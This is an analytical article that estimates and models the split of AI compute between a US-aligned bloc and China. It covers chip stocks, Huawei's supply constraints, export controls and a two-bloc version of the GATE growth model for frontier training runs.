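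ChinaTalk's figure includes data centers that Chinese companies built for their own use in Southeast Asia. The Chinese bloc is defined to include chips held abroad, so a strict reading would move those data centers into Q₂, but no published estimate separates them from ordinary rentals. ChinaTalk also argues that long-distance delays rule out using the remote chips for large-scale training. A reader objected that the distance from China shouldn't matter much for training, and that China's restrictions on exporting user data are the likelier obstacle. The objection seems right, because the heavy communication in a training run is between chips in the same building.

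### What the units hide

An H100 equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed, usually in 8-bit operations per second, and ignores memory. That probably understates China's capacity to run models. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but ample memory bandwidth, and is arguably better for inference, according to ChinaTalk. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as just 224,000 H100 equivalents. The measure could also overstate the capacity of Huawei's chips, which may not reach their rated speed in practice. This possible error is becoming more important because, by rated speed, Huawei has supplied more of China's computing power than Nvidia since about late 2025.

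China's share looks much larger when measured by electrical power instead of chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China against 56 in the United States, a ratio of only 2.3 to 1. But those figures cover data centers of all kinds, and AI chips in China also need more power for the same computation. Epoch AI's data center directory entry *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. The worldwide figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) work out to about 0.7 kilowatts each. Horinger therefore provides perhaps a third as much compute per gigawatt as the world average.

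### Counting one site from above

Horinger is the best-documented large AI site in China, and the evidence for it is independent of sales records at least in part. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, start from satellite images of the cooling equipment. The type, size and number of cooling units show how much heat a building can shed, and so how much power its servers can draw. Four buildings have dense enough cooling for AI chips, with 286 megawatts of capacity between them, and three of the four seem to be running. (In one image, blurred colours on the fans show that they are turning.)

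To convert the site's power into compute, Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei installs chips about four months after their sale date. On that assumption, the three buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Counting each 910C as 0.76 H100 equivalents, they estimate that the site has 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute.

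Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A site of this size holds about 4% of a 2-million stock, and a hidden Chinese stock several times larger would have to be spread over many smaller buildings. This makes the very high estimates less plausible but doesn't rule them out.

Horinger's growth is a poor guide to how fast China's total compute grows, because a data center expands one building at a time. The site went from 19,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, or about 3.5 times a year, but Epoch AI projects only 141,000 by early 2028.

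### How fast each stock has grown

World growth is the easiest rate to establish. World compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports growth of 2.6 times over the latest year. It also reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is consistent with those rates. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100 equivalents in 2025, buyers added 13.3 million that year. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, or 33 million, the stock will reach 53 million, 2.7 times its previous size.

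A compute stock at first grows faster than sales, then slows towards the same growth rate. If the stock grew 3 times in 2025, calculating backwards gives growth of about 5 times in 2024. This estimate is rough, because growth of 2.8 times in 2025 would lower it to 3.6.

Nobody appears to publish a yearly series for the chips inside China, including smuggled ones, but ChinaTalk's inventory is detailed enough to derive an average growth rate. China legally bought foreign chips equivalent to about 218,000 H100s before the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. Huawei's current chips went into production only in 2024, so they don't count toward the stock at the end of 2023. The smaller Chinese makers' chips, equivalent to 204,000 H100s, could date from before or after the end of 2023. The stock at that point was therefore between 218,000 and 421,000 H100 equivalents, ignoring any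 earlier smuggling. Two years later it was 1.8 to 2.0 million, so it grew by a factor of 2.1 to 3.1 a year.

The US-aligned stock grew 3.0 to 3.2 times in 2025 and probably faster in 2024. China's stock grew more slowly, so its share fell, as Epoch AI also finds in its ownership data. According to Epoch AI, the five largest US cloud companies increased their share of world compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. If the world total tripled each year, their compute grew about 3.2 times a year and everyone else's about 2.6 times. This is only weak evidence that China's share fell, because "everyone else" includes American developers such as xAI.

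China's growth rate for 2026 has to be estimated by adding up domestic production, smuggling and legal imports. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. If Nvidia supplies between half and two-thirds of the 32 million H100 equivalents that the world adds at 2.6-fold growth, Huawei adds 0.6 to 0.9 million. All Chinese makers together add 0.8 to 1.1 million if the smaller ones keep pace. Smuggling might add between zero and 0.5 million, since recent prosecutions have disrupted several large operations. Legal imports might add up to 0.25 million, the number of H200 chips that Nvidia had made for China, according to the Institute for Progress. Together these sources would add 0.8 to 1.9 million to China's existing 2.0 million, so its stock would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9.

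The customs-based count suggests a higher rate. If China still had about 10% of cumulative compute in the autumn of 2026, its stock must have grown by a factor of 2.6, nearly as fast as the world's. Either China's share was well above 10% at the end of 2025, the customs data lag, or the estimate from parts misses some chips. Nothing published so far shows which explanation is right. A range of 1.4 to 2.6 covers both methods, and 2.0 is a reasonable middle value.

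### Three sets of starting values

The table combines these estimates into three sets of starting values for the end of 2025, with growth rates for the following year. In all three, world compute starts at 20 million H100 equivalents and grows by a factor of 2.6. The low-China set uses Epoch AI's ownership share and the smallest estimate of Chinese production. The central set counts every chip inside China, including smuggled ones. The high-China set uses the top of ChinaTalk's range, counts remote chips as Chinese-owned and assumes that China's share stays constant.

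| Starting value | Low-China | Central | High-China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese stock, Q₂ | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 4.8 million |
| US-aligned stock, Q₁ | 19.0 million | 18.0 million | 15.2 million |
| Q₂ in operations per year | 3 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| Q₁ in operations per year | 5.7 × 10^29 | 5.4 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^29 |
| US-aligned share, s | 95% | 90% | 76% |
| Rented to Chinese users, T | 0.6 million | 1.0 million | Included in Q₂ |
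| Chinese growth in 2026 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times |
| US-aligned growth in 2026 | 2.6 times | 2.7 times | 2.6 times |
| Chinese share at end of 2026 | 3.5% | 8% | 24% |

The central set implies a compute ratio of about 12 to 1 between the US-aligned and Chinese blocs at the end of 2026, close to the 14 to 1 ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger. One pair of sites can't confirm a national total, but a large gap between the two ratios would have cast some doubt on the central set.

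These stocks are much larger than GATE's defaults. GATE starts with 10^28 operations a year for running AI, while the central set has 6 × 10^29 for all purposes. Modelers could avoid recalibrating the rest of GATE by applying only each bloc's share to the model's default stock.

A change in US policy could move China from one set towards another within a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* considers the export of 3 million H200 chips, each with roughly the arithmetic performance of an H100. Added to the central set at the end of 2026, they would raise the Chinese stock from 4 million to 7 million and its share from 8% to about 13%. It is better to model this as a one-off addition than as a higher growth rate, because the US government could approve one shipment and refuse the next.

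Uncertainty about China hardly affects the growth rate of US-aligned compute, which stays between 2.6 and 2.7 times a year in all three sets because that bloc owns most of the world total. In the central set, it is 0.01 orders of magnitude a year above the world's rate. Uncertainty about the world total matters several times more, since the difference between growth of 2.5 and 3 times a year is 0.08 orders of magnitude a year. On current figures, a one-world model therefore gets the growth of the larger bloc's compute almost exactly right, whichever estimate of Chinese compute is correct.

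## What makes each bloc's compute stock grow

The growth rates estimated for 2026 result from a loop in which output pays for chips and chips eventually help produce more output. Each bloc has its own loop, and the two differ in how much money flows through them, how much compute a dollar buys and who makes the chips.

### Two budgets and two prices

In a two-bloc version of *GATE*, each bloc has its own output, Yᵢ, to spend and its own stock equation. For bloc i,

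change in Qᵢ per year = Hᵢ × Iᵢ − 0.3 × Qᵢ + Mᵢ

Here Iᵢ is the bloc's spending on chips from its own suppliers, at list price, and Hᵢ is the number of operations a year that a dollar buys there. Mᵢ is the compute that the bloc gains from the other bloc through trade and smuggling, minus what it loses the same way. (This equation is a derivation, as are all the two-bloc calculations below.)

If no chips cross the border, dividing by Qᵢ gives

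growth of Qᵢ = Hᵢ × (Iᵢ ÷ Yᵢ) × (Yᵢ ÷ Qᵢ) − 0.3

A bloc's growth therefore depends on how good its chips are for the money, what share of its output it spends on them, and how large its economy is relative to the compute it already has. That last ratio favours China. If China produces about $20 trillion of the world's $110 trillion and holds a tenth of the compute, it has twice as much output per unit of compute as the rest of the world. With equally good chips and equal spending shares, it would add twice as much compute relative to its existing stock.

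Chinese chips are worse value, though. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which it assumes will cost $20,000. The B300 performs 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar. That more than cancels China's advantage, so China's additions relative to its stock are about 0.6 times the US-aligned bloc's. The central estimates for 2026 have almost the same ratio, with China adding 100% to its stock and the US-aligned bloc adding 170%. The match is partly luck, since chip supply limits China's purchases more than money does.

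The value of H₂ is also uncertain. The two chips are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of inference. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue for the year. That is only $8,000 per chip if Huawei makes the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026. The true average price is probably higher, because Huawei also puts chips in its own data centers, and those may bring in no chip revenue. A two-bloc model could reasonably set H₂ anywhere from 0.3 times H₁ to nearly H₁.

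H also grows as researchers improve chips, and the blocs may have different ceilings. GATE multiplies the growth of hardware efficiency by

(log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H₀)

where H₀ is the starting value. The factor falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling, which by default is 10^23 operations a year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the start. A bloc that can't buy the best manufacturing equipment may have a lower ceiling. If China's were 10^20, its first tenfold improvement would cut this factor to a half, while the same improvement in the US-aligned bloc would cut it only to 0.8. (The figure of 10^20 is invented.)

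### The price of catching up

Because GATE's adjustment cost depends only on the ratio of new chips to existing ones, two blocs growing at the same rate pay the same total as a single world would. For example, a stock that doubles in a year has to add 130% of its starting size, because 30% wears out. At default settings, the new chips cost 16 times their list price, whatever the stock's size. If the growth rates differ, the two blocs together pay more than a single world would for the same number of chips.

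To catch up, a small bloc has to grow faster than the large one, so it pays more for each chip. The table starts from the present ratio of about nine to one and the assumption that the larger bloc doubles its stock every year.

| Smaller bloc's aim | Its yearly growth | Cost ÷ list price | Cost per chip relative to larger bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its share | 2.0 times | 16 | 1.0 |
| Draw level in ten years | 2.5 times | 31 | 1.9 |
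| Draw level in five years | 3.1 times | 59 | 3.7 |
| Draw level in three years | 4.2 times | 142 | 8.9 |

In the first year of the five-year plan, the smaller bloc spends three-quarters as much as the larger one but gets a fifth as many chips, before allowing for its lower H.

The formula's absolute costs are far too high. World compute is growing 2.6 times a year, and the formula implies that this growth should cost 35 times list price. Nvidia's 2026 chips average about four H100 equivalents, and a B300 costs roughly $40,000, so buyers are clearly paying no such premium over the $30,000 that an H100 used to cost. GATE's own starting values have the same problem. If the 10^28 operations a year that GATE provides for running AI are the world's whole stock, then the first year's $200 billion buys chips with a list price of only $13 billion.

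The relative costs in the last column are less sensitive to the settings. Shortening the adjustment time from two years to one, the minimum GATE allows, lowers the five-year plan's relative cost per chip from 3.7 times to 2.7 times. But these relative costs apply only to chips that a bloc has to build factories to make, not to Nvidia chips that a Chinese company imports.

### Two chip supply chains

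An AI chip needs a designer, a factory that prints its circuits on silicon wafers, lithography machines to do the printing, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data. The finished chip needs electricity to run. The table compares the two blocs, mostly using Epoch AI's estimates. The production times are JP Morgan's, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

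| Input | US-aligned bloc | Chinese bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Largest designer's output, 2026 | Nvidia: 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100 equivalents | Huawei: 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100 equivalents |
| Leading factory | TSMC: 224 million transistors per mm² | SMIC: 113 million |
| Lithography | Most advanced machines | Older machines, with a limit near 5 nanometres until about 2030 |
| Makers of HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
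| Time from blank wafer to finished chip | About 3 months | About 8 months |
| Power per H100 equivalent | 0.7 kilowatts (world average) | 2.1 kilowatts (Horinger) |

Memory is currently the tightest constraint on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia can get 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei. Factory capacity is a lesser problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processor dies a month.

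Huawei gets around the memory shortage in several ways. Half of its 2026 output, 750,000 chips, is the 950PR, which uses slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 are older 910C chips that use memory stockpiled before American controls took effect or smuggled since. About 80,000 of the newer 950DT also use smuggled memory. The remaining 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM. Roughly a third of Huawei's output therefore depends on memory from the other bloc, though a two-bloc model would naturally count all of these chips as domestic.

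SMIC's slow production lowers its shipments but not their growth rate. If a factory doubles the number of wafers it starts each year, five extra months in production reduce its shipments at any moment by about a quarter, but shipments still double every year.

The stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Other Chinese designers would get about a third of China's HBM. If they used it as well as Huawei does, China would make about 1.5 million H100 equivalents a year. At that constant rate, with 30% annual depreciation, China's stock would level off at 5 million, not far above the 4 million estimated for the end of 2026. This is a pessimistic case, since it leaves out smuggled memory and chips that don't use HBM. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is that Huawei produces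 12 to 18 million, which would mean its output grows about 3.5 to 4.2 times a year after 2028. China's stock might therefore stall for a couple of years and then grow very quickly, so a constant growth rate would describe it badly.

Electricity probably constrains the US-aligned bloc more than the Chinese one. At the power use in the table, the central estimates for 2026 would require about 21 gigawatts of new supply in the US-aligned bloc and 4 in China. Newer chips should reduce both figures. Nvidia claims its Rubin generation performs 5.4 times as much computation per megawatt as the previous one. GATE has no electricity constraint apart from its distant limit on waste heat.

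### What Chinese developers do with Ascend chips

A chip's rated output adds to a bloc's usable compute stock only if developers can run their models on the chip. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek serves substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model from Ascend 950 hardware. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (word fragments) of input, and answers typically began within 0.28 seconds. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and answers began that quickly partly because a cache already held 97% of the input.

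Training is harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the South China Morning Post wrote that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute in China argues in Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that moving customer traffic to Chinese chips frees high-end ones for developing the next frontier models. In a two-bloc model, Huawei's Ascend chips would then raise the fraction of China's Nvidia chips available for training. More chips also make services cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut the price of V4-Pro as Huawei made more Ascend 950s.

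### Chips that one bloc cannot buy

The two stocks would grow independently only if each bloc made all its own chips and sold none to the other. Let P be the yearly output of US-aligned suppliers, D the output of Chinese ones and M the chips that pass from the US-aligned bloc to China. Then

change in Q₁ = P − M − 0.3 × Q₁

change in Q₂ = D + M − 0.3 × Q₂

Adding the two lines cancels M. If P is fixed, an export ban moves chips from one stock to the other and leaves the world total unchanged. If Nvidia would make fewer chips without Chinese orders, P and the world total both fall. A fixed P is closer to the truth at the moment, because memory is scarce everywhere. Even Nvidia, which gets more HBM than anyone else, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip, according to Epoch AI. Other customers will therefore usually buy the chips that China can't.

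If compute is split nine to one, the same chips have nine times the proportional effect on the smaller stock. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia had made for China would raise a Chinese stock of 2 million by 12.5%, but would raise a US-aligned stock of 18 million by only 1.4% if sold there instead. Export policy can therefore change China's growth rate considerably while hardly affecting the US-aligned bloc's.

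Very few H200s reached China. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, which together is 1% of China's stock. American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 per company, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chips that Chinese companies hold abroad still count in the Chinese stock as defined here. Nvidia forecast no data center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

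On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Until then, the US government had collected a 25% tariff on the chips as they went through the United States. If Nvidia passed on the whole tariff, Chinese buyers got a fifth less compute per dollar. A two-bloc model can represent a tariff as a lower H₂ on imports and a ban as M = 0.

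Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry. In GATE, the harm would come through hardware research, which chip sales help to pay for. But the model's research exponent is only 0.14, so if losing China cut the US-aligned bloc's research budget by 10%, hardware efficiency would grow only about 1.5% more slowly. Huang's case is stronger if a ban speeds up Huawei's progress. According to Epoch AI, this could happen as Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software and Huawei fixes them. Epoch AI considers this process still at an early stage.

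Smuggled memory affects the world's total compute as well as how it is split between the blocs. Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei's do, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 9 in 2028. While memory is scarce, each unit of compute that Huawei gains from smuggled HBM could mean 2.7 fewer units for the US-aligned bloc, or 9 fewer by 2028.

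### Two planners

GATE has a single planner, but in a model with two, the best plan for each would depend on the other's. The usual solution in economics is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither planner could do better by changing only its own. A modeler could search for one by improving each plan in turn while holding the other fixed, though the search might never converge.

Suppose each planner cares only about its own bloc and every research result leaks immediately. A better algorithm improves every chip in the world, so a bloc's share of the benefit is roughly its share of the chips. The US-aligned planner, with 90% of the chips, ignores the 10% of the benefit that goes to China. At GATE's exponent of 0.14, it spends about 12% less on software research than a world planner would. The Chinese planner spends nothing, because the other bloc's research has made further progress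 too expensive for a bloc that gets only a tenth of the benefit. Yet software progress slows by less than 2%. If the blocs were equal in size, total research spending would fall by more than half and progress by about 11%. Free-riding between blocs therefore slows frontier progress only slightly as long as one bloc is much larger.

Free-riding between companies, which GATE represents with its R&D wedge, is potentially much worse. If the wedge is at its default value of 8 and the planner weighs only the immediate gain, research spending falls to about 9% of the optimal level and progress slows by about 29%. (The published equation for the wedge appears to contain a mistake, because an exponent below 1 would raise the planner's perceived return, whereas the text describes a reduction.) GATE's planner also fixes its whole plan at the start and never corrects its underestimate of how productive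 research is. Two rival governments would surely revise their plans as they watched each other.

Rivalry can also make both sides spend more. The Tullock contest is a simple model of such a race. Two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. In equilibrium each spends V/4, so together they spend half the prize's value. A world planner who didn't mind which side won would spend nothing on the contest.

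Both sides spend less when the race is uneven. The B300 provides 3.4 times as many operations per dollar as the Ascend 950DT. If one side has to pay 3.4 times as much for the same compute, each side spends 18% of V instead of 25%, and the disadvantaged side wins 23% of the time. The equal spending is unrealistic, because China can't get as many chips as it would like at any price. But the general result, that a large disadvantage discourages both sides, suggests that export controls could reduce spending in both blocs as well as lower China's chance of winning.

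The contest would also probably lead two planners to put more of their AI budgets into chips, and less into research, than a single planner would. Research spending has a weak effect on progress in GATE, so if each side's chance of winning depended on its pace of software progress, each would spend only 3.5% of V. If the chance depended on new chips instead, each would spend about 9%, assuming GATE's default adjustment costs and stocks that double every year. Chips also don't leak to the other side as ideas do. Whether two planners would spend more in total depends on how much each government values winning, which GATE doesn't model.

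### Could one bloc outgrow the rest of the world?

If a bloc's growth rate rises with its size, a lead in output or compute keeps widening. Davidson explores this possibility for whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. Once AI can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth may then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates this with

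Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

In this formula, an economy's growth rate is k times its size. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output and another with 40, and they share nothing. The larger bloc's output goes to infinity in a finite time, and by then the smaller bloc's has only tripled, to 120. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but the larger bloc could have more than 99% of world output before it did.

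Davidson considers several objections to this argument. Because countries trade, he treats the trading bloc as the relevant unit, and a bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States alone has about a quarter, though Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise that to around 70%. With its allies, it already has more than half. No country is self-sufficient, especially in chips. But if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, the larger bloc would still be larger, and it could separate gradually to limit the losses. Davidson also considers whether the winners would fear setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 outgrew the other 49, the 51 might then split in the same way. He thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could prevent that.

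Davidson finds the objection that followers copy the leader fairly convincing. The leader has to discover each technology, while the others can buy, steal or reverse-engineer it. American companies would also want to sell AI services to foreign factories, and the new machines would then be built abroad. Davidson concludes that a leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a US-led coalition that extends today's chip controls. One reply is that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because few people would know them.

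The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest, and describes a strategy of global dominance through technology exports. By Davidson's reasoning, these exports would earn the United States money but also help other countries keep up.

GATE gives a large bloc less of an advantage than Davidson's formula does. As AI takes over all tasks, output in GATE becomes roughly proportional to accumulated capital and compute, so two blocs with the same technology and saving rate grow equally fast whatever their sizes. Size helps only through research. If the larger bloc had nine times the research budget and no research leaked between the blocs, its chips and algorithms would at first improve 9^0.14, or about 1.36, times as fast as the smaller bloc's.

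## The largest training run when each bloc can use only its own chips

If developers can train only on chips in their own bloc, each bloc has its own largest training run, and the bigger of the two sets the frontier. The one-world product of software efficiency, run fraction and compute stock becomes the larger of two products:

frontier run = max(S₁ × u₁ × Q₁, S₂ × u₂ × Q₂)

Here uᵢ is bloc i's run fraction. This maximum rule does not appear in Davidson's report or *GATE*, but it is derived from their equations, as are the two-bloc results below. To isolate the effect of chips, both blocs are assumed to have the same software for now.

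### The cost of a constant share

Suppose the leading bloc always holds the same share s of world compute, Q, and puts the same fraction u of its chips into its largest run as an undivided world would. Taking logarithms gives

log₁₀(frontier run) = log₁₀(S × u × Q) − log₁₀(1/s)

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. The split makes the largest training run smaller by a fixed proportion but doesn't change the frontier speed.

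If s is 0.75, the American share of the systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the loss is 0.125 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or three months of progress at the 0.5 OOM a year that Davidson's simple version averages. At the central estimate of 90%, the loss is 0.046 OOM, or about five weeks. The larger of two blocs must hold at least half of the total, so the loss can't exceed 0.30 OOM, or about seven months.

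If the frontier advances at a steady speed, a delayed start doesn't change how long takeoff lasts. A frontier that reaches the 20% automation threshold three months late also reaches full automation three months late.

### What the starting value already contains

Subtracting this loss from a model's starting run would usually be a mistake, because the run's size already reflects the division. GATE starts from an estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google trained without Chinese data centers, when the world's compute was already divided among countries and companies. Dividing an observed run by world compute gives u₁ × s, where u₁ is the run's share of its bloc's compute and s is the bloc's share of world compute. If a run used 0.1% of world compute and its bloc holds 75% of the total, the same run used 0.133% of the bloc's compute.

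In a model fitted to a real run, the split matters only once the run fraction approaches its ceiling. Suppose that no run can take more than 10% of the compute within a developer's reach, roughly the level that Davidson's full model reaches a few years after wake-up. The largest run on record used about a thousandth of world compute, so the fraction could still rise 100-fold (2 OOMs) in an undivided world, but only 75-fold (1.875 OOMs) in a bloc with 75% of the chips. If the fraction triples each year, it reaches the ceiling after 4.2 years in the undivided world and after 3.9 years in the bloc. The two forecasts are identical until the bloc reaches its ceiling. The bloc's frontier slows down three months earlier than the undivided world's and stays 0.125 OOM lower afterwards. With a 90% share, the bloc's frontier slows down about five weeks earlier than the undivided world's.

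GATE needs slightly different treatment because it combines one company's training run with a worldwide supply of chips. Its figure of 10^28 operations a year for running AI is based on two estimates for all the world's AI hardware, 10^29 and 3 × 10^29, which GATE reduces because developers could probably never obtain all of it. A two-bloc version should therefore keep the starting run unchanged and multiply the supply by the bloc's share, s. If a twentieth of the supply goes to training, a share of 75% cuts the largest run's growth in the first year from elevenfold to 8.5-fold. This makes the run 0.11 orders of magnitude smaller after one year, and the gap then rises slowly towards 0.125. Growth slows mainly in the first year, so looking at that year alone could make the slowdown seem lasting.

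GATE also doesn't limit the share of compute that goes to training, so its planner could make up the loss by giving training 6.7% of the bloc's compute instead of 5%. That would leave less compute for the AI systems doing useful work.

### When the blocs grow at different rates

Now let the two stocks grow at continuous rates g₁ and g₂, with equal and constant run fractions. The growth of the world total is the average of the two rates, weighted by share:

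world growth = s × g₁ + (1 − s) × g₂

The frontier grows at g₁ for as long as the first bloc's stock is larger. A one-world model therefore gets the frontier speed wrong by (1 − s) × (g₂ − g₁). For this error to be large, the smaller bloc has to hold a substantial share and also grow at a very different rate. If the smaller bloc grows faster, it takes over the frontier at the crossover:

years to crossover = ln(Q₁/Q₂) ÷ (g₂ − g₁)

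For illustration, suppose the larger bloc starts with 15 times as much compute and doubles its stock every nine months, while the smaller bloc doubles every six. That is growth of 2.5 times a year against 4 times. The crossover comes after ln(15) ÷ 0.462, or about 5.9 years. (All of these numbers are invented, and at present China's stock is probably growing more slowly than the US-aligned one.)

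| Years from start | Smaller bloc's share at start | World growth, OOMs a year | Frontier growth, OOMs a year | Error of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.41 | 0.40 | +3% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.43 | 0.40 | +7% |
| 4 | 30% | 0.46 | 0.40 | +15% |
| Just before crossover (5.9) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | +25% |
| 8 | 73% | 0.55 | 0.60 | −9% |

At the crossover, the frontier's growth rate jumps from 0.40 to 0.60 OOM a year, although neither bloc's compute stock changes suddenly. The world total also grows smoothly, so a model that treats the world as a single bloc would show neither the slow period nor the jump.

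A 25% error in the growth rate can't build up for long, because the world total is never more than twice the larger stock. The frontier therefore always stays within a factor of two of what the world total would support. In the example, the largest run grows about 225-fold by the crossover, while a one-world forecast from the same starting run would have it growing 422-fold. At that point the forecast is 0.27 OOM too high, or about eight months of progress. After the crossover the gap closes, because the new leader's stock makes up a growing share of the total.

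The date of the crossover is much less certain than the size of the error, because it depends on a small difference between two growth rates. If the smaller bloc's compute doubled every seven months instead of six, it would need 10 years to catch up, and at eight months it would need 23. The date also depends on the run fractions, because the maximum rule compares training runs, not stocks. If the smaller bloc put three times as large a fraction of its chips into its largest run as its rival did, it would take the lead after 3.5 years, when it still had only a third of its rival's compute.

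In the central estimates for 2026, however, the US-aligned bloc grows faster, at 2.7 times a year compared with 2.0 for China. The world total then understates frontier growth by 3%. If those rates continued, China would never overtake the US-aligned bloc, and a one-world model would become more accurate every year. After three years, China's share would fall to about 4% and the error to 1.3%.

### Developers do not use a whole bloc's chips

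All of this treats a bloc as though it were a single developer, which neither bloc is. The run fraction is really the product of two fractions, d and i. The first is the leading developer's share of its bloc's compute, and the second is the part of that developer's compute that goes into its largest run:

frontier run = S × i × d × s × Q

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of the five largest American developers was using at the end of 2025.

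| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives an estimate of 1.64 million based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending. The DeepMind and Meta figures depend on guesses about how Google and Meta divide their chips among AI research, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

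The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. That is 38% of the 16 million in operation if chips start work three months after their sale, and about half of those in operation if the delay is six months. These totals leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter. OpenAI probably couldn't switch those chips to training, so it makes sense to exclude them here.

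SpaceXAI carried out the largest training run on record, although it had the least compute of the five developers. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2.6% of what SpaceXAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform in a year. SpaceXAI had 3.8% of the world's operating compute, so the run took about a thousandth of what the world's operating chips could perform in a year. The record may well be incomplete, because Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025. Even so, the company or country with the most chips doesn't necessarily carry out the largest run.

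Estimates of i also vary more than estimates of s. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), which supplies the compute figures for the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024. If compute is split evenly between research and customers, Denain and Wu's spending figures imply that final runs used around 5%. Dean's figure covers all training, while theirs covers only the final runs of released models. But an eightfold difference is 0.9 OOM, about 20 times the effect, in OOMs, of removing China's 10% of world compute.

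### When the bloc's boundary starts to matter

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 12% of the US-aligned bloc's operating chips. Its cloud suppliers could provide more without using any from the Chinese bloc. For now, the leading developer's compute depends mainly on how much it can pay and how quickly its suppliers can build.

OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in 2025 while the world's grew threefold, a relative gain of log₁₀(4/3), or 0.125 OOM. Losing a quarter of the world's chips (s = 0.75) reduces available compute by the same factor, so one year of outbidding other users was enough to offset such a split.

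Outbidding other buyers for chips can raise their price. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips in early 2026. Long contracts also tie up much of the remaining supply, but companies can still rent chips, even from rivals. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 1 alone has about 15% as much AI compute as there was in all of China at the end of 2025.

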